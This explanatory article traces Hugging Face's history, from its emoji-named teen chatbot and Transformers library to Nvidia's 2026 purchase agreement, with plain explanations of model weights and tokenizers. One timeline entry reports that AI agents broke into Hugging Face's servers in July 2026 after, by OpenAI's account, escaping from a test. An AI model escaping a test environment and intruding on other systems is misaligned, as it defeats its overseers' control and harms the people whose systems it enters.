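# Hugging Face: from emoji-named chatbot startup to Nvidia acquisition target

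## What is Hugging Face, and what has Nvidia agreed to buy?

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main public website for sharing artificial intelligence models. People upload models and datasets, and others download them, mostly for free. The company also writes free software for running the models and sells hosting and other services to businesses. It started in 2016 with a chatbot for teenagers and took its name from the emoji of a smiling face with open hands. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by early December.

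Most of the site's users build things with AI, and many people who talk to a chatbot every day have never visited it. In his announcement of the purchase, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) says that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. Its users share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, which are mostly small programs for trying out a model in a web browser. Nvidia would get the website, the software, the brand and a staff that numbered about 250 in 2025, but not the models, which belong to whoever made them.

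The popular version of the company's history comes from Fortune's article of 3 September 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), in which three French entrepreneurs in New York found a name on their phone keyboards and ended up with a $13 billion sale. "Scrappy" was a founder's own word: Thomas Wolf had written on X about "a tiny team of scrappy underdogs". The outline is right, but Forlini lists 200,000 "enterprise clients", while Huang wrote only that 200,000 companies use the platform. Users include any firm whose engineer once downloaded a free model, and Huang did not say how many of the companies pay.

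### Models and weights

What people mainly share on the site is files of numbers, and a small example shows what the numbers do. Suppose a bakery gets two hundred emails a day and wants a computer to pick out the complaints. A programmer could give some words a score: +2 for "refund", +1.5 for "stale", −0.5 for "please", and zero for everything else. The computer adds up the scores and flags any email with a total above 1. "Please refund the stale loaf" comes to 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3, so it goes to the top of the pile. In symbols, the total is

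s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x counts how often a word occurs in the email and each w is the score for that word.

This is a model, though a very bad one, and the w's are its weights. In practice, the programmer starts with random weights instead of picking them by hand, and gives the computer a few thousand old emails that the staff have already sorted. When the total for a real complaint is too low, the computer slightly raises the weights of the words in that email. After a false alarm, it lowers them. It goes through the emails repeatedly until the mistakes stop getting rarer. This process is called training. Running the finished model on new mail is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

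Adding up words can give the bakery the wrong answer. "My refund came, thank you, and the bread wasn't stale this time" scores 3.5, higher than the real complaint. A useful language model has to account for how words affect one another, so it replaces the single sum with many layers of sums, each feeding the next, and has millions or billions of weights instead of the bakery's three. Most current language models arrange those layers according to the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each layer, the computer works out how much each of the other words in the passage should count in interpreting a given word, so "wasn't" can change what "stale" contributes.

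Transformers, with a capital letter and an s, is a software library that Hugging Face publishes. A library is a package of ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. The bakery's programmer could build a transformer from Google's published description, as a large AI company might, but it would take a long time. With the library, a few lines of code fetch a model, load its weights and run it on an email. Despite its name, the library also handles some models that are not transformers. It is open source, meaning that its code is public under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

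A few thousand emails are enough to teach a computer to recognize a complaint to a bakery, but far too few to teach it English from scratch. So the programmer would start with a pretrained model, whose weights somebody else has already set by training it on a huge amount of general text, and then train it a bit further on the bakery's emails.

The bakery can do this on its own computer only if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so a customer has to send the text to computers that run Claude and pay for the answers. People in the industry often call open-weight models "open source" too, even when the company has withheld the training data and training code. In that case, the bakery could run and adjust the model, but it couldn't find out what text the model was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

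Each model on the Hub, Hugging Face's website, has its own repository, a project folder with a record of every change. The bakery's repository would contain the weights file, a short settings file giving the number and size of the layers, and a page describing what the model is for. If the programmer uploads new weights in March and they turn out to miss half the complaints, February's version is still in the record.

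### Why a file of weights is worth having

Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing, and running it, which is called inference, is cheap by comparison. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every word-piece (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) in the training text, while inference takes about two per weight for every word-piece the model processes.

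Training a model with N weights on a trillion word-pieces of text, a normal amount today, takes 6 × N × 1,000,000,000,000 operations. Handling one email of 500 word-pieces takes 2 × N × 500, or 1,000 × N. Training therefore takes as much arithmetic as handling six billion emails, whatever the model's size. At two hundred emails a day, the bakery would need about 80,000 years to handle that many.

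Somebody else has already paid for all of it, so the bakery only has to download the result. Its customers' emails also never leave the building, and the model's maker cannot switch off or raise the price of a copy already on the bakery's disk.

A model's size limits who can run it. Each weight typically takes up two bytes. The smallest model in SmolLM, a family that Hugging Face released in 2024, has 135 million weights and takes up about 270 megabytes, which any laptop can handle. BLOOM, a model from a research project that Hugging Face helped to start, has 176 billion weights and takes up roughly 350 gigabytes. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so anyone who wants to run it has to buy or rent expensive chips. Free weights put a large model within reach of a university department or a mid-sized firm, but a small business such as a bakery would do better with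 a small model.

Huang made the same case in the announcement, saying that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced systems "without training every model from scratch". The argument holds even though he has a commercial reason to like it, since everyone who runs a model needs a chip.

### The founders

None of the three founders came to the company from an AI laboratory. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, grew up in La Bassée, a small town in the north of France where his father had a lawnmower shop. As a teenager, he and his older brother sold hundreds of imported motorbikes and quad bikes on eBay, according to Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a friendly 2023 profile published by Sequoia, one of Hugging Face's investors. As a student, Delangue built UniShared, a website for sharing what happened in lectures with people who weren't there.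 He then turned down a job at Google for one at Moodstocks, a Paris startup with a phone app that recognised objects through the camera. This was his first contact with machine learning. He left in 2012, four years before Google bought Moodstocks, and did product and marketing work at several more startups, all of which were acquired.

Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer, co-founded the startup Glose and ran its technology from 2013 to January 2015. He spent the rest of that year as a software engineer at another startup, Stupeflix, and in January 2016 became an adviser to the French deputy minister for digital affairs. He left that post for Hugging Face in August 2016. These dates come from *Who is the CTO of Hugging Face in 2026?*, a profile page from the software vendor Clay and not the strongest of sources.

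Wolf, the chief science officer, took the least direct route to AI. He studied at the École Polytechnique near Paris, worked on lasers and plasma at a national laboratory in Berkeley, California, and did a doctorate in physics on superconducting materials. Then he got tired of how long physics experiments take, earned a law degree and spent five years as a patent attorney. Some of his clients in 2015 were AI startups. In his own account in *Thomas Wolf*, a speaker page for the Athens festival Panathenea, he looked into the mathematics behind their products and found that most of it was "re-branded statistical physics". He began teaching himself the subject from books and online courses.

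In 2016, Delangue and Chaumond, who had been friends for years, signed up for an online Stanford engineering class and gathered a study group of about three dozen people, including Wolf. Wolf already knew Chaumond from engineering school, according to Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*, and Eifling adds that the two played in a band together.

Accounts differ on whether Wolf was there at the start. Contrary Research and Forlini both count three founders in 2016. Others say he joined in spring 2017, although none of the biographies here gives that date. Eifling's account falls in between, saying that Delangue and Chaumond had invited Wolf to work with them by the time the course ended. Wolf's own recollection could fit either year. He says that about a year after he started studying AI, a friend asked whether he wanted "to start something crazy ambitious with Hugging Face", which sounds as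 if the company already had its name. Deep Neural Notebooks' *DNN 2* (2019), a podcast page from December 2019, introduces him as chief science officer and doesn't mention founding anything, but this is weak evidence because the host may simply have used his job title. Hugging Face now lists him as a co-founder, and the accounts differ by some months at most.

### Timeline

- 2016: Delangue and Chaumond start Hugging Face in New York, with Wolf either alongside them or soon to follow. The company goes through Botcamp, a programme for chatbot startups run by the investor Betaworks.
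- March 2017: The chatbot app launches. Delangue announces $1.2 million from investors in his launch post, Product Hunt's *Hugging Face*.
- Late 2018: Google releases BERT, a language model built on the transformer design. Within a week Hugging Face has a version working in PyTorch, a rival to Google's own programming framework, and gives it away.
- December 2019: The company raises $15 million to develop its language-processing library.
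- July 2022: BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face and others launched in 2021, releases BLOOM.
- August 2023: Investors including Nvidia put in $235 million, at a valuation of $4.5 billion for the whole company.
- 2025: Hugging Face turns down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to the Financial Times. Delangue has not confirmed the offer, as Forlini notes.
- July 2026: Hugging Face discloses that AI agents have broken into its servers. OpenAI says that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test.
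- 3 September 2026: Nvidia announces that it has agreed to buy the company.
- 28 October 2026: The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, writes Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.
- 4 December 2026: The deal is still open and still needs clearance from regulators. Nvidia is aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

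## What was the original chatbot, and why was it named after an emoji?

The first Hugging Face was an iPhone app in which teenagers texted with an imaginary friend. Each user had their own bot, which came without a name or gender. Users swapped jokes, selfies and news about school with it for a minute or two at a time. When the app launched in March 2017, VentureBeat wrote that its "entire purpose is to be fun". Delangue later described Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa to Eifling as "extremely boring". He compared his own bot to a pet, a Barbie doll or a Tamagotchi, the Japanese toy whose owner has to keep a digital creature alive.

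Microsoft had already built chatbots for conversation. Xiaoice was drawing tens of millions of people a month in China, and Delangue told VentureBeat that this was his benchmark. Tay, Microsoft's English-language bot, ended in a racist fiasco in 2016.

### Botcamp and the name

Delangue and Chaumond built the first version at Botcamp, a programme run by Betaworks, which starts and invests in young businesses. Nearly 350 teams applied through a chatbot for ten places, VentureBeat reported at the time. Each successful team got $200,000, advice and a desk in Manhattan if it wanted one, according to The Village Voice's *Best Place to Build Your Bot Business*. The programme ran from 5 May to 8 August 2016, and the teams showed their work at a Demo Day on 3 November, according to Betaworks' *BotCamp* page.

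Most chatbots then did one narrow job. Betaworks, Hugging Face's first investor, had made one called Poncho that talked about the weather. If someone asks a weather bot "Will I need an umbrella in Boston tomorrow?", the program only has to find a place and a day in the message, look up the forecast and put it into a prepared sentence. Programmers call this intent extraction. Delangue and Chaumond wanted a bot that could chat about anything, so it couldn't rely on a short list of things to look for. John Borthwick, who runs Betaworks, recalls in *Hugging Face + Nvidia* (2026) that they also wanted users to name and shape their own AI rather than share one. He remembers only Delangue and Chaumond coming to Botcamp, which fits accounts that Wolf joined in 2017.

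The founders had to enter a company name on the application form, so they put down their favourite emoji as a placeholder. They meant to change it but never did. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the purchase, Parekh (2026) takes this story from a Wall Street Journal profile of the founders. The emoji was quite new. The Unicode Consortium, which keeps the standard list of characters for computers, had added it in 2015.

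One of the founders told it slightly differently on a podcast, saying they had expected to keep the name "for a few weeks" until "the community started to put it everywhere". CEOInterviews' *Julien Chaumond on community* credits the remark to Chaumond, but the clip comes from an interview with Delangue. The two versions are compatible, though there was hardly a community in 2016, and the placeholder must have lasted its first months mostly because nobody replaced it. The founders also joked about becoming the first company to list on a stock exchange under an emoji instead of letters. The emoji appears in the purchase price instead, as the first six digits are its Unicode number, which Cook (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Easter Egg*.

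### How the bot worked

Delangue (2017) gives the fullest description of the app in *Becoming friend with an artificial intelligence*, an article for the alumni magazine of the French engineering school Télécom Paris. He and Chaumond started with film subtitles. A computer needs a huge number of messages paired with replies to learn how to reply, and private conversations are hard to obtain. Subtitles are plentiful, and each line can serve as the reply to the line before it. If one character asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the next line is "I wouldn't miss it", that makes one training example. The method is crude because subtitles don't usually show who is speaking, so the "reply" may be the same character continuing, and because film characters talk about some subjects, such as murder, much more than teenagers do.

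During Botcamp the founders also put an experimental chatbot online, which Chaumond and Delangue called "a fun side project". Its design came from a Google research paper. One neural network turns the incoming sentence into a list of numbers, and a second uses the list to produce a reply one word at a time, with no replies written in advance. Delangue wrote in the Product Hunt thread *Deep learning chat* that users sent it 20,000 messages in a few hours. The results were often nonsense. When a user asked the bot where it had been, it answered that it wasn't going anywhere, and two messages later that this was "a secret between us". Delangue said that the answers were "all over the place" and that the real product was a hundred times better. Chaumond trained a follow-up on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of advice sites, and wrote in Product Hunt's *Deep Learning Personas*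 that there was "a ton of work" to do before its answers made sense.

The app changed as the founders watched people use it. The first version replied instantly, which made most users uncomfortable, so the founders added a delay. Users wanted to show the bot their pets, so the founders let them send pictures. Users soon sent selfies too, and the bot sent its own in return. One user received a cartoon girl with brown hair and purple lips in front of a city skyline, and another got his own photo back with a filter over it, as a prank.

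Users also talked about their friends and hobbies, so the founders gave the bot a memory. The bot would prompt a user to type "My husband's name is" followed by the name, and the program could then store whatever came after "is" and use it in a later message. If someone said they hated something, the bot told them it had added it to a list of things they hated.

The bot's mistakes sometimes exposed the templates it was filling in. Justin Caffier, who spent a few days trying to befriend it for VICE in 2017, introduced himself and was greeted as "undefined", the value that the programming language JavaScript gives to a variable that has not been set. Later he told the bot that he felt depressed, and it promised to remember that he was "feeling hi I am feeling depressed today". A network that generates its own sentences makes other kinds of mistakes, like those of the side project. Caffier came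 to suspect that he was talking to a branching script, and he was probably right about a large part of it. In his launch post on Product Hunt, Delangue described the app as a mix of existing chatbot technology and deep learning, which means training networks with many layers.

### How emoji taught a computer about feelings

Delangue wrote that the more people chatted with the bot, the more it mattered that it could tell how they felt. "With the help of the MIT", the company added a neural network trained on 1.2 billion tweets containing emoji. He didn't name the network, but it was almost certainly DeepMoji. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017) presented DeepMoji that August. Bjarke Felbo was at the MIT Media Lab, the team trained DeepMoji on 1,246 million tweets, and Hugging Face published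 its own version, called torchMoji.

DeepMoji avoids the need for hand-sorted examples like the bakery's emails by using emojis as labels. Sorting messages by emotion is slower than picking out complaints, and people are more likely to disagree about the answers. The existing collections were also tiny, and one standard set of emotional news headlines had only 1,250 examples. But people on Twitter had been labeling their own messages with emojis for years. In "my phone died right before the concert 😭", for example, the emoji labels the emotion in the message.

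The researchers removed the emoji from tweets and trained the network to guess which one had been there. They started with 56.6 billion tweets and kept those in English that contained at least one of 64 common emoji and no web links. They excluded tweets with links because the feeling in them might be about the linked page. A tweet with two different emoji became two examples, one for each. They also repeated examples that had rarer emoji, so that the network couldn't do well just by guessing the popular ones.

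Using emoji as labels avoids the need to label tweets by hand, but the labels are unreliable. Many people use the crying face for laughing, and a smiley can soften an insult. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by deciding in advance which emotion each emoji stood for. Felbo and colleagues instead trained the network to learn from the tweets how people used each emoji.

The network picked the right emoji 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing, and the right one was among its top five guesses 44% of the time. The task is harder than it sounds because several emoji would suit most messages. A simpler program that takes little account of how the words fit together had the right emoji in its top five 36% of the time.

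Guessing emoji prepared the network for other tasks. The researchers then trained it a little further on small sets of messages that people had labelled by hand. With 1,000 labelled tweets, it could tell positive from negative 88% of the time, compared with 62% for the same network without the emoji training and 82% for the best earlier method. It also beat earlier methods at spotting sarcasm, which is useful in an app for teenagers. DeepMoji was a pretrained model, and the company was using it well before it became known for giving such models away.

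Delangue didn't explain how the emotion reading affected the bot's replies. At launch, before DeepMoji came out, VentureBeat reported that the bot already used a person's tone and word choice to decide which news to bring up and which animated pictures to send. A better reading of tone would presumably have guided the same choices, so that "mum took my phone again" got sympathy instead of a joke. By 2018 the company had models for sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and image recognition, according to *Cheeky AI Chatbot Wants to be your BFF*, a short NVIDIA post about Hugging Face, which used NVIDIA chips through Google's cloud service.

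### Better answers didn't bring users back

The key measure for a free app is retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. During the private test, the team tried to raise it by making the bot smarter and its answers more accurate, but users came back no more often. Delangue told VentureBeat that the attempt had been a mistake, and that retention for entertaining bots has nothing to do with accuracy.

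Delangue's pitch at the time, as Parekh reports it, was that the bot wouldn't always give the right answer but would always give a funny one. This makes sense for a bot that nobody relies on, unlike Alexa, which has failed if it plays the wrong song. When a user asked the Hugging Face bot where it was, it replied that a robot could presumably choose, so it was going with the Bahamas. That reply contains no information, but for a bot meant to entertain, it is better than a correct answer about a data centre.

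The app's other features follow from this. The bot asked a lot of questions, such as "Did you sleep well?", which could let the user do most of the talking. *'Hugging Face' is a Mobile Chat Bot That Offers Companionship* (McQuarrie, 2017) describes how the bot "levelled up" as the user chatted, with points and achievements to collect. After a few exchanges it would leave, saying it had homework or a phone call, which also meant it left before running out of things to say. It sent more messages to people who sent it more. When Caffier believed the bot and left it alone for the evening, the app warned him that his bot's score was too low and it would have to be terminated.

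The retention finding is weak evidence. Delangue gave no figures, and the test covered a few thousand people, most of them aged 13 to 20. The team also couldn't test a highly accurate bot, because nobody could build one in 2016, so they could learn only that making bad answers somewhat better didn't help. They did care how accurately the bot read the user's mood, or they wouldn't have added a network to detect emotions.

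In a press release, Hugging Face (2018) said the bot "doesn't want to be useful", but also mentioned that it could set reminders.

### How many people used it?

The company published message counts far more often than user counts. All the figures below come from the company, and no outsider checked them.

| Date | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A few thousand teenagers and over 1 million messages in six months of private testing | Delangue's launch post |
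| March 2017 | 50 interactions a day; 50,000 selfies in all | VentureBeat |
| December 2017 | Over 20 million messages, or over 15 million | Delangue |
| 2018 | Over 100 million messages, about 1 million a day | NVIDIA |
| 11 July 2018 | Over 200 million messages, over 1 million a day | Hugging Face |
| 2023, looking back | Over 1 billion messages | Eifling |

The 50 interactions a day must be per person, since 50 a day in total would come to only about 9,000 in six months. A million messages in six months is about 5,500 a day, or around 110 people a day at 50 each, probably with more people towards the end. So "a few thousand" was the number who had tried the app, and far fewer used it daily.

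The December 2017 article gives 20 million messages in its opening paragraph and 15 million in the company description at the end, probably because nobody updated the description. To get from 20 million to 200 million by the following July, the bot would have needed about 865,000 messages a day for seven months, over ten times the average rate since launch. That is possible if the growth came early. By 2018 the bot was also on Kik and Facebook Messenger, messaging services that many teenagers already used.

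It also isn't clear what counts as a message. The July press release says in one place that Hugging Face has "received" over 200 million messages and in another that it has "exchanged" them with users. If the 200 million includes the bot's own messages, people sent roughly 100 million. Some messages had no human sender at all, since Borthwick remembers someone connecting two of the bots to each other, which brought down the servers. He also says users were exchanging over a million messages a day soon after Demo Day in November 2016. That can't be right if the total four months later was a little over a million, and he is probably misdating the 2018 figure.

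The company also tracked users' emotional responses to the bot. In the launch post, Delangue says that over 30% of the test users had expressed some emotional connection, with phrases such as "I love you". In 2018 the company reported that 820,000 of the first 100 million messages were laughs, such as "lol" or "haha", and that 455,000 thanked the bot for cheering the user up. Delangue took this as proof that an AI can make people feel better. But only about one message in 120 was a laugh and one in 220 a thank-you, and teenagers also type "lol" when they aren't amused.

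### Adelina, Wyatt and the selfies

The best evidence that people could grow fond of the bot comes from an MIT Technology Review writer, who was embarrassed to have done so after using the app for three weeks. Gotcha!'s *It's embarrassing but true* reprints the article. The writer's bot called itself Adelina and claimed to be 17. Their early conversations were dull. Then the writer typed "I'm sad", and Adelina sent a row of broken hearts and asked what was wrong. The writer was missing a baby daughter who was at daycare, and Adelina asked for the child's name and more about her. These questions required little understanding of babies, but the writer felt a little better, and after some weeks was annoyed when other people were rude about the bot.

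The writer recognized the technology's limits. When asked whether it liked movies, Adelina replied that everyone loves movies, and it sometimes called itself a robot.

Caffier had a much worse experience with a similar bot. His was called Wyatt, also claimed to be 17, and sent him the same picture of a girl in overalls three days in a row. It changed the subject when he asked about politics, religion or its own programming, and he gave it two stars. More seriously, he reported that the bot just stored the information when he said he was depressed, and that the app had no evident safeguard against an adult flirting with a bot that presented itself as a 17-year-old.

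Another VICE article dealt with selfies and privacy. The bot demanded a selfie almost at once, before asking the writer's name, and would not continue without one. The writer refused, then asked what the company would do with the picture. Both times the bot gave the same reply, telling the writer to take a photo from the keyboard. It finally accepted a picture of the actor Luke Perry. The privacy policy, which the writer had to look for, allowed the company to use people's information to show them products and to share non-identifying data with third parties for marketing. VICE noted that these terms were much like any other site's. But it was unusual to demand a photo of someone's face before showing them the terms, in an app aimed at people as young as 13.

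Delangue told VICE that the company added selfies because users wanted to send them, and that selfies were teenagers' main way of communicating emotions. He told a Product Hunt user who had been stuck in the same loop that people who don't like selfies wouldn't like the app "as it is now". Neither reply addressed the complaint that the bot kept asking after users said no.

On launch day, another Product Hunt user worried that lonely or depressed teenagers would talk to the bot instead of to people. Delangue answered that the company had seen the opposite. He called the bot a "trainer" for social life because it asked users whether they had seen friends that day and told them to talk to the boy they liked. He offered no data. Nine months later he wrote, as a sign of success, that users became "mad, nervous and impatient" when the bot stopped answering. That reaction fits the Product Hunt user's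 worry at least as well as it fits Delangue's claim.

Nobody outside the company could see how the app would make money, and Delangue didn't pretend to have a plan. In 2017 he told MIT Technology Review that the company was building the AI first. In 2018, after the company raised another $4 million, AlleyWatch, a New York startup publication, asked him again, and he said he was lucky to have investors who let him develop the technology "without focusing so much on monetization". He told Alworth, of the news channel Cheddar, that with the new funding the company wouldn't need to earn money for the next few years. He aimed to make Hugging Face the most-used conversational AI in the United States within six months.

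## Why did the company drop the chatbot for open-source software?

By the end of 2018, Hugging Face was becoming well known among AI researchers rather than American teenagers. That November, Wolf rewrote a new Google language model so that more people could use it, and the company gave the code away. Researchers elsewhere began adding models of their own. During 2019 the founders decided to build the company around this software, now the Transformers library, and at some point they gave up the chatbot.

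Hugging Face was still reporting about a million chatbot messages a day in mid-2018, and Wolf's team had been working on models similar to BERT before Google released it. The usual account, in which the app failed and the company got lucky one weekend, is therefore only partly right, though the dates given for that weekend are well supported.

### The code behind the bot

The founders had used and published free code since the chatbot's first months. Chaumond and Delangue made their Botcamp side project with Neuralconvo, a free package that reproduced the design in Google's paper. Later the company published torchMoji, its version of the emoji network. In a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast, *Clément Delangue — The Power of the Open Source Community*, Delangue attributed this to the field's habits, as researchers often publish code with their papers.

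By 2018 the team had moved on to transformers. OpenAI had released GPT, a model trained to predict the next word of a text, and Wolf adapted it for conversation. The team trained it further on example dialogues to produce each speaker's next line. They entered the result in a chatbot competition at that year's NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and came first on the automatic measures.

Some months later the company published a tutorial based on its competition entry, *How to build a State-of-the-Art Conversational AI with Transfer Learning*. The team had cut the code from more than 3,000 lines to fewer than 250. A reader could train the model on a rented computer for less than $20 because OpenAI had already done the general training.

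Automatic measures compare a model's output with what a person wrote next. They don't measure whether a teenager would want to talk to the bot again, and the founders had already found that better answers didn't bring users back. So the team could win the competition without fixing the app's main problem.

But the tools had other uses. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, quotes a company insider as saying that conversation was the hardest task in machine learning, and that the tools for it could serve "all NLP tasks" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the use of computers to handle human language). Code that loads a pretrained model and feeds it text is as useful for sorting customer complaints as for chatting about school, and far more people had text to sort than wanted to build a companion chatbot.

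### A weekend with BERT

Google released BERT in October 2018. Google trained it by hiding words in a huge amount of text and having it fill them in. In "The baker took the ___ out of the oven", the words after the gap help as much as the words before it, and BERT uses both. GPT uses only the words before, which makes it better at writing, while BERT is better at tasks such as sorting texts into categories, where the whole text is available from the start.

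Google's code ran only on TensorFlow, Google's own framework (a toolkit that handles a neural network's arithmetic and training). In 2018, TensorFlow programmers normally laid out the whole calculation before running it. PyTorch, developed mainly at Facebook, ran each line in turn, so a researcher could stop halfway and look at the numbers. Many researchers preferred PyTorch, and Hugging Face used it heavily.

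Moving a model from one framework to the other is slow, careful work. Wolf had to rewrite every step of BERT's calculation in PyTorch, then copy Google's weights, about 110 million in the smaller version, into the right places. If he had misplaced a block of weights, the program might still have run but given worse answers. The project's description file, Hugging Face's *PyTorch Pretrained BERT* (2018), calls the result an "op-for-op" version, meaning each operation in the original has a counterpart in the copy.

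In the podcast interview *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025), Delangue remembers Wolf proposing the job on a Friday. Delangue and Chaumond agreed, to see whether anyone was interested. Wolf worked all weekend and announced the code on Twitter on Monday. The post got a thousand likes, which Delangue calls "a huge thing for us".

The dates fit this founding story. The oldest lines in the description file are from Friday 2 November 2018. By Monday 5 November, Google was telling BERT's users about the PyTorch version and confirming that it reproduced Google's results. Delangue's earlier recollection that the code came out two days after BERT is also roughly right, since Google had published its own code only at the end of October.

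It's less clear who did the work. Delangue credits Wolf alone, but the interviewer's site for *Why Open Source AI Beats Big Tech* (2026), a video interview with Wolf, summarises him as describing a small team. Wolf says in the interview that it started in Brussels.

### Three names in a year

The company first called the package pytorch-pretrained-bert, a name that became inaccurate after a few weeks. The dates below come mostly from the project's page on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

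| Date | Name | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2018 | pytorch-pretrained-bert | BERT for PyTorch |
| 30 November 2018 | pytorch-pretrained-bert | Two more Google versions of BERT, one of them multilingual |
| February 2019 | pytorch-pretrained-bert | The description file now lists GPT and Transformer-XL, a model for longer texts |
| 16 July 2019 | pytorch-transformers | XLNet and XLM, two newer designs; 27 sets of weights, up from ten |
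| September 2019 | Transformers | Works with TensorFlow as well |

Hugging Face's *Releases* has the November entry. By February the project's old name no longer fitted, so the team jokingly called it "The Big & Extending Repository of pretrained Transformers" in the file's new title. The main initials spell BERT. Hugging Face announced the first change of name in its July notes.

The founders describe the growth a little differently. Delangue remembers adding GPT a few weeks after BERT. Wolf told Sharma, in *The Past, Present and Future of Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf*, that the GPT code came first, for the competition, and that the team then merged it with the BERT code into one library. Both accounts can be right if Delangue means the date when GPT joined the public package. Wolf's order matters more for the accident story because it means the team already had a working transformer model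 when BERT appeared.

Outside researchers then began asking whether they could release their new models through the library, and the company agreed. One of the 27 sets of weights in the library in July was a German BERT that the company Deepset had trained and provided. Delangue also recalls a contribution from people who now work at the French AI company Mistral, though he calls their model XLNet. He probably meant XLM, since one of its two authors, Guillaume Lample, later co-founded Mistral.

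Wolf had started the project because BERT ran only on TensorFlow. By mid-2019, TensorFlow users were complaining to Delangue that it was "so unfair" that the library ran only on PyTorch. The team added TensorFlow support and removed PyTorch from the name. According to the release notes, people could now install either framework or both. A programmer could train a model in PyTorch, save it and load it in TensorFlow, which many companies used to run finished products.

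### From an email to a label

*Transformers*, an October 2019 paper by Wolf, Debut and colleagues, gives the fullest early description of the library. They limited what a user has to learn to a configuration, a tokenizer and a model. To see what each one does in the bakery's email sorter, suppose a customer writes, "My croissants arrived squashed."

The configuration lists the settings that describe the network's shape. For the smaller BERT, these include twelve layers, 768 numbers for each piece of text and a vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces. The configuration does not contain the network's weights.

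The tokenizer cuts the email into the word-pieces, or tokens, that the model was trained on. The email might become "my", "croissant", "s", "arrived", "squash", "ed" and a full stop. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end. It then looks up each token's number in the vocabulary, where "my" might be 12 and "arrived" 3,370. The email is now a row of nine whole numbers.

The model then replaces each whole number with a list of 768 numbers, and its twelve layers adjust these lists according to the other tokens in the email. By the last layer, the list for "arrived" reflects that something arrived squashed. The list for the start marker contains information from the whole email, and the library uses it to sort the email.

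A small extra layer, called a head, turns this list into a label. It works like the bakery's first model, with a weighted sum of the 768 numbers for "complaint" and another for "not a complaint". If the two totals are 2.1 and −0.9, the probability of a complaint is

e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.95

and the email goes to the top of the pile.

The head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, plus two constants. Only these numbers start out random. The programmer trains the head on emails that the staff have already sorted, usually adjusting BERT's own weights slightly at the same time. Delangue estimated that a similar job, separating urgent customer emails from the rest, would need a couple of thousand examples.

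All of this takes a few lines of code because each of the three parts loads with the same command, from_pretrained, followed by a name such as "bert-base-cased". The library downloads the right files and keeps a copy. It can also identify the model's design from its name, so a programmer comparing BERT with XLNet can change the name and keep most of the program the same.

Switching models also means changing the name used to load the tokenizer, because each model has its own, according to PyTorch's documentation for the library. If 12 means "my" in one vocabulary and "oven" in another, a mismatched tokenizer and model will turn the customer's email into gibberish, possibly without an error message.

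In Snorkel AI's *Productionizing ML Research With Thomas Wolf* (2021), Wolf says that he and his colleagues at first considered only the model important, and that separating the tokenizers from it later was "painful". He also counts that separation among the decisions that made the library popular. The idea for it came from tensor2tensor, an earlier Google library, and the idea of easily loading shared weights came from AllenNLP, a library from the Allen Institute for AI.

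The library looks uniform to its users, but the team deliberately kept the code for each model design separate and close to the version its inventors had published. A researcher could therefore add a new model without first fitting it to everyone else's. However, a mistake that several designs share may need to be fixed in each one.

### What researchers did before

In early 2018, researchers could already download free models, but comparing three of them might require three sets of code written by people who had moved on to other papers, two frameworks, and three ways of preparing the same text. Delangue complained to VentureBeat in December 2019 that the big companies' research code was "extremely hard to use and not maintained", and gave the example of BERT, which had had no new release since May. The same companies sold ready-made language services, but customers couldn't look inside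 them or change them much. Delangue was selling an alternative, but the number of people who adopted it suggests he was right about the research code.

Most people could not afford to train a model from scratch. Wolf and colleagues estimated that repeating the training of RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, would cost about $100,000 at Amazon's prices. Facebook had used 1,024 Nvidia chips and 160 gigabytes of text. Lux Capital, which led Hugging Face's December 2019 funding round, credited the company in *Our Investment in Hugging Face* with saving its users "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in computing.

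Google and Facebook had paid to train the models and were already giving the weights away. Hugging Face's library saved programmers time, perhaps a few days or weeks for each model. This was worth a lot because thousands of people would otherwise have done the same tedious work separately.

Google and the PyTorch developers also had collections of downloadable models, TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub. Wolf and colleagues argued that because these covered every kind of machine learning, they lacked what people working with text needed, such as tokenizers and a common way to use different models.

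### How fast the library spread

By the time the October 2019 paper appeared, more than 200 research papers had reported using the library, and over 120 people outside the company had contributed to it. Several older language libraries, including AllenNLP and spaCy, had incorporated it or connected to it.

By December the library had over a million installs and about 19,000 GitHub stars, according to Lux Capital, and more than 1,000 companies were using it in their products, including Microsoft's Bing, according to VentureBeat. Finkle's podcast page from the following year, *There's a Code for That*, also lists Apple and Grammarly. Hugging Face had 15 employees and about 200 contributors at the time of the December figures.

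These figures are rough. A star is a bookmark, and many people star code they never run. An install is a download, so a company whose computers reinstall the library every night adds 365 installs a year. The number of companies must be partly a guess, since anyone can install the library without telling Hugging Face. Lux Capital also mentions more than 30 models "in a 100 different languages", which makes the collection sound broader than it was. Wolf and colleagues counted a little over ten models that covered languages other than English, two of which covered more than 100 languages each.

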